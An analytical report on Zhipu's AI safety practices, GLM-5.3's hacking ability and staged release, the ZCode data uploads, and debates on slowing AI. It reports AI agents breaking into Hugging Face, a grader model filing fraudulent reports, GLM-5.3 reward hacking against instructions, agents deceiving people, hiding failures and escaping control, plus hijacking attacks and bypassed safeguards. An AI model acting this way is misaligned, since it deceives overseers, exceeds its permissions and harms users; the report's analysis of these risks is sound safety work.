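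Anthropic did not conclude that safety could wait, however, and the premise doesn't imply it. If researchers can study a danger only once a model has it, they should be ready to study it as soon as it appears, with secure places to run the tests and people watching. OpenAI had neither in July. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that OpenAI had not already been monitoring whole sequences of actions, which he thought should be standard.

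The safeguards OpenAI needed did not require AGI or even a new idea, and it already had most of them. It was using AI monitors to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. It also found that the instructions and controls in its public product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during the same test.

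The premise can justify building a dangerous model but not publishing its weights, because researchers need only one well-guarded copy to study how it hacks.

### Falling behind

A company controls the safety of its own models wherever it ranks. Leading does bring more influence over others, because other developers copy the leader and governments listen to companies with important products. But groups with no advanced model also have influence. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's incident, and a small organisation called Active Site led the biology trial. It would also be awkward for Zhipu to argue that a laggard has no influence, as it already trails the American developers and, on most recent evidence, Moonshot.

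Every competitor can make the same argument. If Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek each cut safety work to get ahead of the other two, they may end up in the same order as before, with less safety work done. The argument also depends on the winner using its lead for safety at some point, but a company that has always had a close rival will probably still have one when it reaches AGI.

Neglecting safety can also make a company fall behind. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models, moved staff to security and alignment, and delayed its next flagship, Astra. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The company said the work had brought significant costs and delays to its research. Monitoring the tests properly would almost certainly have cost less than responding to the incident did.

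### Zhang Hongjiang's case for moving effort now

Zhang Hongjiang, the founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued almost the opposite in late September 2026, the same month as Tang's reported remark. In an interview in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*, he said developers should put more energy and money into testing whether models are safe and reliable than into extending what they can do, and that "this is what we should start doing today". Zhang founded the academy in 2018, and Tang later led the training of WuDao 2.0 there. Zhang was previously a senior technology executive at Microsoft and the chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and he now also invests in start-ups.

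Zhang's main evidence was the July incident. He distinguished between AI misused by criminals, AI designed to do harm, and AI that causes damage its designers never intended. He feared the third kind most, because it can choose its own course of action without recognising the risk. In 2024 he had helped to draft the statement on red lines that Zhipu's chief executive also signed. According to the Chinese version of the interview, the statement covers AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, helps to make weapons, carries out cyberattacks or deceives people. Zhang thought AI might now have crossed some of those lines. Zhipu is heading towards another with its plan for self-training, though for now people set the goals and review risky changes.

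Two of his other concerns also apply to Zhipu, although he did not name the company. He said that open-weight models are easier to misuse. He also expected agents with long memories to be an important research direction and a source of greater risk. Developing such agents is one aim of Zhipu's Touch High programme.

To show how much effort he had in mind, Zhang recalled a Berkeley professor asking at an AI safety meeting three years earlier what share of nuclear power research spending goes to safety. Zhang's interviewer guessed 95%. That guess makes a poor target for AI. Nuclear engineers have known how to generate electricity for seventy years, so it is natural that much of their remaining research is about safety, whereas AI developers are still finding out what their systems can do. The comparison does show that an industry can come to devote most of its research to safety, but in nuclear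 power that took serious accidents.

Zhang accepted the strongest argument for prioritising capability, saying that if one country stops, another will catch up. He therefore did not expect companies or countries to restrain themselves, and wanted an international system to coordinate and supervise them. He recognised that this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons, because nuclear tests leave physical traces and AI models are software. Still, he thought national interests should give way when humanity's survival is at risk.

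Zhang argues convincingly against giving safety only token resources, but he doesn't establish how much it should get. A company in Zhipu's position could answer that it can't spend more on testing than on research while its competitors do the reverse. Zhang more or less agrees, since he doesn't rely on companies to restrain themselves. Competition might excuse a company for spending less on safety than it should, but it can't excuse having no safety team, tests or plan, and going without them would save little money anyway.

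### When the work has to start

The claim that safety research can wait until AGI arrives is the easiest version of the view to test, because it depends mostly on dates. Five years is a reasonable guess for how long the research needed to make AGI safe would take. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, and it reached the public with ChatGPT in late 2022. In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team within a year.

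A company that expects AGI in January 2035 could start the research in January 2027, start in January 2030 to finish exactly on time, or wait for AGI. The table shows when the research would be ready relative to the arrival of AGI.

| AGI arrives in January | Start in 2027 | Start in 2030 | Start when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 years late | 5 years late | 5 years late |
| 2032 | On time | 3 years late | 5 years late |
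| 2035 | 3 years early | On time | 5 years late |
| 2040 | 8 years early | 5 years early | 5 years late |

The company that waits is five years late however long AGI takes. The company that aims to finish in 2035 will be ready in time only if AGI arrives when forecast or later. If AGI arrives in 2029, before that company planned to start, the best it can do is start immediately.

Starting early also uses money and computing power that could have gone elsewhere. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from January 2027 to January 2043, which makes 2035 the average, and that a company starting safety work in January 2027 will have tested methods in January 2032. If it starts a month later, it will have them a month later. There is a 5 in 16 chance that AGI arrives before 2032, in which case the delay adds a month without tested methods, and an 11 in 16 chance that it arrives afterward,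 in which case the company has the methods ready one month less before they are needed. Starting immediately is therefore better if a month of being late is more than 2.2 times (11 divided by 5) as bad as a month of being early. Anyone who thinks AGI could cause a catastrophe should put the ratio far higher.

The calculation assumes that early research is as useful as late research, which LeCun would dispute. But early research would still help if only some of it carried over. If only two-fifths did, a company that had finished five years of research before AGI would have three years of work left when AGI arrived, instead of the five it would have if it had waited.

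A better objection is that AI will do the research itself. If AGI could compress five years of safety work into six months, waiting would matter much less. Developers already use AI heavily in research, so some acceleration is likely. But people would have to trust safety research done by the system whose safety is in question. Forlini reported that in October one of the models OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. The same AGI would also speed up work on its successors, so AI could advance a lot in those six months. To check the AGI's safety research, a company would also need methods and experts it had developed beforehand.

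To start safety work when AGI arrives, the company would also have to recognise that it had arrived, which is hard without an agreed definition. The company would be making this judgement itself, and it could declare AGI too early or too late, because an announcement might lift its share price but would also trigger the safety work it had put off. If it recognised AGI two years late, the five-year gap in the table would become seven years.

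Developers can be slow to learn even what their existing systems have done. The four incidents that OpenAI added to its list in October all happened in June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September.

A company could avoid having to define AGI by starting safety research at the first clear warning. That leaves enough time only if abilities grow slowly enough after the warning, and self-training is meant to make them grow faster. At OpenAI, less than seven weeks passed between an agent's first unauthorised use of the internet, on 26 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face. That was enough time to turn on an existing monitor but too little to develop a new one. If models also build the training tasks and mark the results, as Zhipu intends, fewer people will be able to see a warning.

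Companies that publish weights have even less time. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because it had never released them. Zhipu could not do this with a published model, and, as Inferential Gap noted, it has acknowledged that no developer can guarantee control over what people do with public weights. OpenAI expects open models to reach abilities like those of its July agents soon. If open models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, as Barry found for publicly released models, that would happen in early 2027. A developer of open models therefore has to finish its safety work on hacking before it publishes a model with those abilities, and Zhipu has been releasing a major model about every two months.

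## What Zhipu has done about safety

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a government summit in Seoul, Zhipu and fifteen other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about extreme risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign there, and it highlighted this in the prospectus for its share listing, according to Inferential Gap.

The signatories promised to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk they would consider intolerable. A model might cross a threshold, for example, if it gave an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. Each company would explain how it tests its models against the thresholds and what it does when a model comes close to one. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or release the model. The companies agreed to publish frameworks covering this before the next summit,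 in Paris in February 2025.

Zhipu missed that deadline. A public tracker of the commitments showed no evidence that Zhipu had acted in any of their five main areas. The tracker covered only what companies made public, and Zhipu may have tested its models privately. But Zhipu had also promised to publish a framework, so private work would not have been enough to meet the commitments.

Zhipu does not appear to have published a framework since. This also weakens Tang's statement in July that superintelligence and superalignment research must advance together. Without thresholds set in advance, the company has to decide each time whether its models have got too far ahead of its safety research, usually with a release date approaching.

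### Safety reports and outside ratings

Leading American developers usually publish a safety report with a major model, describing which dangerous abilities they tested for, how the model responded to harmful requests and what risks remain. Zhipu published no safety results in its launch post for GLM-5.1. In May 2026, Inferential Gap reviewed that post and the latest documents from other leading Chinese developers, and found no safety results in any of them.

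The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu and two other Chinese companies a D or D- in its safety index of December 2025. The best grades, a C+ or C, went to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute grades companies largely on what they disclose, so a careful but secretive company would do badly.

The most detailed outside test of Zhipu's safeguards before GLM-5.3 came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), whose *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software and had no openly malicious instructions. The safeguards evidently responded more to the wording of a request than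 to the work requested.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. It did better against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's own automated attacks, which adapt to their target, needed more attempts to succeed against it than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against American ones.

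CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but the American models it was compared with had their developers' extra filters, so the comparison may understate the safety of Zhipu's hosted service. It is still a realistic test of an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it as CAISI did.

Zhipu had reported no results for safeguards or hijacking, so outsiders had to rely heavily on CAISI, an office of the US Department of Commerce, the same department that put Zhipu on the Entity List. Several of CAISI's findings are favourable to Zhipu, so they don't read like an attack, but the company could have made itself easier to judge by publishing its own results.

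### The interpretability pledge

Zhipu's largest safety promise is the plan in Tang's July letter to put "ten-billion-level" resources into mechanistic interpretability. 每日经济新闻 reported the pledge without a currency or deadline. Tang presumably meant yuan, or about $1.5 billion.

Researchers can record every number inside a language model as it works, but they can't easily tell what the numbers mean, because one artificial neuron may be active for many unrelated ideas and a single idea may involve thousands of neurons. Interpretability researchers look for patterns of activity that correspond to a single idea. They then strengthen or weaken a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models. When researchers strengthened it, the model mentioned the bridge in conversations about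 almost anything.

The same approach might reveal patterns connected with deception, or with a model's awareness that someone is testing it. A developer could then check whether a model behaves well in a test only because it recognises the test. This would be especially useful to Zhipu if models take over more of the training of their successors. But nobody has shown that interpretability can do this reliably. Inferential Gap mentions sceptics who think the field has produced few practical results and rests on flawed assumptions. Even if interpretability succeeded completely, it would not stop a criminal from misusing a downloaded model.

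RMB 10 billion is more than ten times Zhipu's revenue for the first half of 2026 and about a sixth of what it raised in July and September combined. At the first-half rate, the company's entire research spending would take two years and four months to reach that sum.

Zhipu would also find it hard to spend RMB 10 billion on interpretability researchers alone. Its employees cost about RMB 1 million a year each on average, so 500 new researchers would cost about RMB 1 billion over two years. Most of the rest would probably go to computing. That makes the pledge harder to check, because "resources" could include computing power that Zhipu also uses for ordinary research.

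There is little evidence yet of whether Zhipu is keeping its promise, and its latest accounts do not cover the period since the letter. Inferential Gap suggested that substantial hiring for interpretability would be an early sign of sustained action, but no hiring or research on that scale is publicly known. Five months is a short time to build a large research team, so it is too early to say Zhipu has broken the promise. It could remove much of the doubt by publishing a budget.

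### GLM-5.3's hacking ability

In August Zhipu had to make a more immediate decision about safety, because GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. This was partly deliberate, as Zhipu had let the model practise cybersecurity tasks in closed environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3, the page that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, describes the model's hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. Inferential Gap found the word a little misleading, since Zhipu had added material on software flaws to the training. The two accounts can be reconciled if, as the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says, Zhipu meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more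 than the company intended.

Zhipu's own results show the difference. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm a known flaw in a program. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test how far it can get in turning flaws into working attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
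| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 130 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym received a lot of attention, but it was only 0.7 percentage points, or about ten of the test's 1,507 tasks, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The model's improvement at building attacks is far too large to be explained by chance. It more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and solved over three times as many ExploitGym tasks, although the American models remained well ahead on both.

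The figures are Zhipu's own, but outside tests broadly support them. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, close to Zhipu's 24.4%. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

GLM models also found flaws in software that people use. Zhipu reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some around 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Zhipu worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with several Chinese security companies.

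Reports differ on how serious the flaws were. SC Media describes 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as critical or high.

Zhipu did two useful things with this ability. It opened a public ledger that records the flaws and whether it has disclosed them. This makes part of its safety work unusually easy to check, because the affected software's maintainers can say whether a flaw is real and whether Zhipu told them about it. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that scans the code of open-source projects, helps their maintainers fix what it finds and supports responsible disclosure. Volunteers run many of these projects and could not afford a professional security review.

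### The staged release

On 14 August Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

The screening and monitoring work only when customers use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's own services. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusals that Zhipu trained into the model, and can remove them.

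The company planned the release in this order:

1. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan could use the model at once, with Zhipu's filters in place. So could users of ZCode, Zhipu's programming tool.
2. Selected security partners would test it in controlled settings.
3. Zhipu would open the API.
4. It would publish the weights after finishing its safety evaluations and attempts to break the safeguards.

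*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) described this as a limited release to trusted partners, which makes it seem stricter than it was, because a Coding Plan subscription cost as little as $18 a month. The delay limited access to the weights much more than to the model. That was a sensible priority, since Zhipu can block a customer who misuses the model on Zhipu's service.

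A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. Inferential Gap reached the same conclusion. Moonshot had released Kimi K3's weights eleven days after the model became available, apparently for technical reasons, and Zhipu planned to wait only about three days longer.

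Two weeks may have been enough time to test how the model responded to a set of harmful requests, but not for the rest of the world to prepare. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Zhipu had found more than 2,400 flaws, and anyone with the weights could use the same model to look for others.

Inferential Gap also thought Zhipu should not have fixed a date in advance. It preferred the approach of Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, which says that each stage of a release should depend on the results of the last and that the stages need not end with publishing the weights. With a fixed date, a team that finds a serious problem on the twelfth day has to persuade the company to break a public promise. TechNode (2026) reported that the weights would follow "additional safety evaluation", which left Zhipu some room to wait longer,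 but Zhipu did not say what result would make it wait.

Zhipu seems to have been less cautious with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. It released the weights in late August, the same week it confirmed that the model was Ox Alpha. Flash may be much worse at hacking than the full model, in which case a shorter process would be reasonable.

The two weeks ended on 28 August, and the full model's weights were public by 6 September. The model card gives results for sixteen benchmarks, including the three hacking tests. It gives none for refusals, attempts to break the safeguards or the model's behaviour after someone has altered it. Inferential Gap had written in August that how much Zhipu disclosed about its safety evaluations at this point would be an important test of its intentions. Zhipu may have done the evaluations thoroughly, but the card doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 passed them or what the criteria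 for passing were.

By then the decision was irreversible. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month, though many were probably repeated or automatic. Other developers have posted 37 compressed versions and three retrained ones.

### Outside tests of GLM-5.3

The main outside assessments of GLM-5.3 appeared after its weights were public, too late to affect the release. In its assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for open models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. On any of these estimates, an attacker who cannot get the best closed models can get something similar within months.

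Anthropic's assessment was harsher. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that Zhipu had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", because simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and gains commercially if customers or governments come to distrust open models, so its judgment needs independent support.

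Some of that support came from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the offensive tasks Irregular set, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

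Irregular also found a problem unrelated to misuse. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after the testers had told it not to (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A customer who checks only whether the code works would not notice this. Zhipu's efforts to prevent reward hacking during training may have reduced the behaviour, but they did not eliminate it.

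One argument for weaker safeguards in cybersecurity is that defenders often have to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real, and the flaw may go unfixed if a model refuses to help. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because safeguards kept leading American models from helping with its investigation. Zhipu has said that an open world needs "an open shield". But a defender's request can look exactly like an attacker's, and a downloaded model cannot check who is asking.

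OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Anthropic first gave an early version of Mythos to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. Zhipu restricted the weights only temporarily. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to the launch of GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

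*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* expressed less concern. It noted that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks when the British and American institutes tested it in July, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in about 20 on average. That is reassuring about Kimi K3, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same benchmark a few weeks later.

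### The ZCode uploads

In September Zhipu had a more ordinary safety failure. ZCode, the programming tool through which some users first got access to GLM-5.3, had been sending their projects to a server without their knowledge. A technical blogger called ferstar discovered this, according to 元变量's *智谱唐杰，为什么急了？* (2026).

Ferstar found that ZCode had compressed a 10-gigabyte project into a 313-megabyte encrypted file that contained almost everything of value in the project. Whenever a user was logged in, the desktop program packed up the whole workspace in the background and sent it to storage on Alibaba's cloud.

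The upload included the project's complete history and the program's own settings. A project's history contains every earlier version of its code, so it can include passwords or customer data that someone deleted years ago. A coding tool has to send some code to a server if the model runs there, but it doesn't normally need the whole history to answer a question about one file.

ZCode encrypted each upload so that only the holder of a private key in the cloud could open it. Encryption protects a file from thieves, but here it also kept users from opening the file to see what ZCode had taken.

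Zhipu apologised twice and brought in two outside witnesses, the government-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the security company NSFOCUS. 元变量 considered the response prompt but thought that no explanation could change the fact that ZCode had uploaded the data, whatever the motive. Outside experts can confirm that a new version of ZCode no longer uploads the data, but they would find it much harder to establish that nobody copied or used the files already uploaded.

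The affair was commercially serious because companies are unlikely to keep paying for a tool they suspect of taking their source code. Zhipu had recently told investors that ZCode had more than two million users, and coding had given the company predictable recurring income for the first time.

This was a failure of privacy and data security, not an extreme risk from AI. The uploads would have been just as wrong in an ordinary text editor, and they are little evidence of whether GLM could help to build a weapon. But the incident affects how far customers can rely on Zhipu's internal checks, because Zhipu released a tool that took so much from its users, and an outsider had to discover it. Customers have to trust Zhipu in a similar way when it releases a model after a safety evaluation that nobody else can see.

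### Zhipu and other developers

Inferential Gap argued that Zhipu's actions were unprecedented for a Chinese AI company and expected them to put pressure on other Chinese developers to follow. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign up in Seoul. It explained publicly why it was holding back a model, opened a ledger of the flaws it had found and offered maintainers a way to find more. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was more cautious about biology and harder to hijack than other Chinese models.

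Zhipu's lead over Moonshot is smaller on hacking, where it was ahead mainly in how openly it discussed the problem. CAISI and UK AISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive operations. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had behaved much the same way in CAISI's attack-building tasks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's.

The same newsletter still places Zhipu and other Chinese developers behind the leading American ones, which have more transparent and rigorous ways of testing for extreme risks and reducing them. The difference is clearer in what the companies publish than in what goes wrong. Reuters identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents built on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions, but it found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's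 control, as agents at American companies had. That may be partly because incidents at companies that publish little are less likely to become known.

Inferential Gap also explains why a Chinese company might do less about safety even if its leaders worry about AI. Chinese rules focus on problems such as illegal content and misinformation, and do not require a company to publish a safety framework or test for dangerous abilities. China also has fewer independent groups that criticise companies for neglecting safety. Being on the Entity List makes it harder for Zhipu to work with Western researchers, who may fear legal trouble or bad publicity.

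Computing power is another constraint. OpenAI has said that one of its safety systems accounted for up to 16% of the computing used in some product launches. If Zhipu did the same, it would have to take that capacity from paying customers or from training. This argument was stronger before July. Zhipu has since raised about $9 billion, so it can afford to test its models properly, and publishing the results would cost almost nothing.

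Zhipu followed the same general order with GLM-5.4, so staged release seems to be becoming its normal practice. When it publishes that model's weights, it could include the refusal tests and other safety results that were missing from GLM-5.3's model card.

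## What Zhipu's position means for proposals to slow AI

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the day before Zhipu announced its financing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Zhipu signed its share placement the same day, though no source suggests the deal was a response. Zhipu matters to Amodei's proposal because American developers will find it harder to slow down if well-funded Chinese developers carry on.

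### Amodei's essay and the reaction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because models were helping to build their successors. The break-in at Hugging Face in July had also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

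He did not ask anyone to stop training models. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each advance safe, and proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government help, because some agreements of this kind may be illegal.
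3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that were still too weak. He now thought there was plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

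Amodei also wanted to keep China behind in AI. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, but also that slowing AI globally would require China's cooperation (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

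Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied within hours that Amodei was right, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps. President Trump disagreed, so the US government was not offering to slow down either. The day after the essay appeared, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, Associated Press, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and, because it was well ahead, should not work with China on AI (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

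China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded on 14 September that all parties should work together on AI and that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's computing power.

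### Why a slowdown depends on the other side

A developer that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one side fails.

In this example, two sides each decide whether to slow down. Both would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, whichever side caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if only one does and 20% if neither does. If only one side slows down, the other gains a lead worth a certain number of points, and the side that slowed down loses the same number. The table gives one side's expected result for two values of the lead.

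| What happens | Lead worth 15 points | Lead worth 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides slow down | −5 | −5 |
| Only this side slows down | −30 | −23 |
| Only the other side slows down | 0 | −7 |
| Neither side slows down | −20 | −20 |

If the lead is worth 15 points, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and end up with −20, when slowing down together would have given each −5. An agreement would have to punish cheating to change that. If the lead is worth only 8, each side prefers to slow down as long as the other does too. It should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same, and inspections might provide that much confidence.

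Much therefore depends on how valuable a lead is, and Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead implies that it is very valuable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei mostly asserts this danger without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. If each government overestimates what the other would gain from a lead, they could fail to reach an agreement that would benefit both.

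However, American developers are ahead, so they can slow down for a while without losing their lead. Suppose they are 12 months of work away from some dangerous ability and the best Chinese developers are 15 months away. That three-month gap is about the same as the one between the best open-weight model and publicly available American models in early December.

| Scenario | American developers reach it | Chinese developers reach it | Delay before anyone reaches it |
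|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody slows down | Month 12 | Month 15 | None |
| Americans work at half speed | Month 24 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Americans at half speed, Chinese at two-thirds speed for lack of chips | Month 24 | Month 22.5 | 10.5 months |
| Both at half speed | Month 24 | Month 30 | 12 months |

If Chinese developers keep going at full speed, an American slowdown delays the dangerous ability only by the length of the American lead, however much the Americans slow down. This is why Amodei combines slower development with limits on chips. In this example, a chip shortage that cut Chinese progress by a third would more than triple the delay. The chip limits work by holding China back, which helps explain why Chinese commentators call the plan containment.

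The table probably understates what an American slowdown could achieve. Chinese developers learn from American models, partly through distillation (training one model on another's answers), so they would have less to learn from if American progress slowed. American companies also have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead is longer than the public one.

### What a well-funded open-weight developer changes

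If an open-weight developer reaches a dangerous ability in month 15 and publishes the model, anyone with enough computers to run it gains that ability, whereas a closed developer reaching it would add only one more company. An agreement on slowing down would therefore have to cover publication as well as training, and it could not undo earlier releases. Other developers can also improve a published model with further training, which is how Zhipu made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model.

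Zhipu also makes it more expensive for American companies to slow down. If Anthropic holds back a model for six months, some customers will switch to Zhipu's GLM, a cheap alternative that has nearly caught up. They can use it without dealing with Zhipu, because American cloud companies run GLM too.

The September financing makes Zhipu less likely to slow down for financial reasons, at least until its bond falls due. A shortage of chips or intervention by the Chinese government is now more likely to slow it than a lack of money.

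Open-weight models do have one advantage for a slowdown agreement, because anyone can test them. The US government learned a lot about GLM-5.2 by downloading it, without Zhipu's permission or help. Inspectors would find it much harder to find out what a closed developer has in its laboratory. Zhipu's published models are also behind the best American ones, so it spreads dangerous abilities more than it creates them.

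### Whether Zhipu's plans show what China will do

Zhipu's fundraising and Tang's reported remark are weak evidence that China will not slow AI development, although that conclusion may be true.

Tang's remark is unconfirmed and conflicts with much of what he has written. Even if he made it, he was speaking for himself or at most for one company. Raising money also doesn't show that a company would refuse to slow down. If Zhipu's $5 billion financing showed that, Anthropic's recent computing deals would show the same about Anthropic. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists those deals, including $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale and more than $100 billion with Amazon.

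Zhipu probably will not slow down by choice, though its choice may not matter much. It has told investors to expect rapid revenue growth, has a large debt due in September 2027, and plans to automate much of the work of training models.

One reason is that Chinese developers could refuse to slow down and still fall further behind, because they have much less computing power than American ones. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, drew a different conclusion from this shortage. He said in September that Chinese developers might not yet perceive the risks that American ones do, and "may need to speed up their pace" until they can. He also wanted to balance development with managing risk. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab agreed that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things, because their models are more advanced.

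Xu is probably right that it's easier to take a danger seriously after seeing it firsthand. But Chinese developers can read detailed accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, and they will face such risks soon without speeding up, since the US government put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking. Huawei makes AI chips, so it would profit if Chinese developers took Xu's advice.

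Export controls slow Chinese developers whether or not their government agrees to anything, but they also make an agreement less attractive to Beijing. Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of "throttling" China to obtain a deal that binds both countries. Washington could then trade away its chip limits as part of the deal, whereas Amodei wants to keep them in place during negotiations. Trading them away is risky because China would keep the chips if it later broke the agreement.

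The Chinese government could also order Zhipu to slow down, whatever its founder thinks. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's AI race is inseparable from the aim of preserving the Communist Party's control. A party with that aim has a reason to restrain AI that it thinks might escape control, but also a reason to push companies forward if it fears American dominance more. Which of these the party fears more is a better predictor of the future pace of China's AI development than Zhipu's funding.

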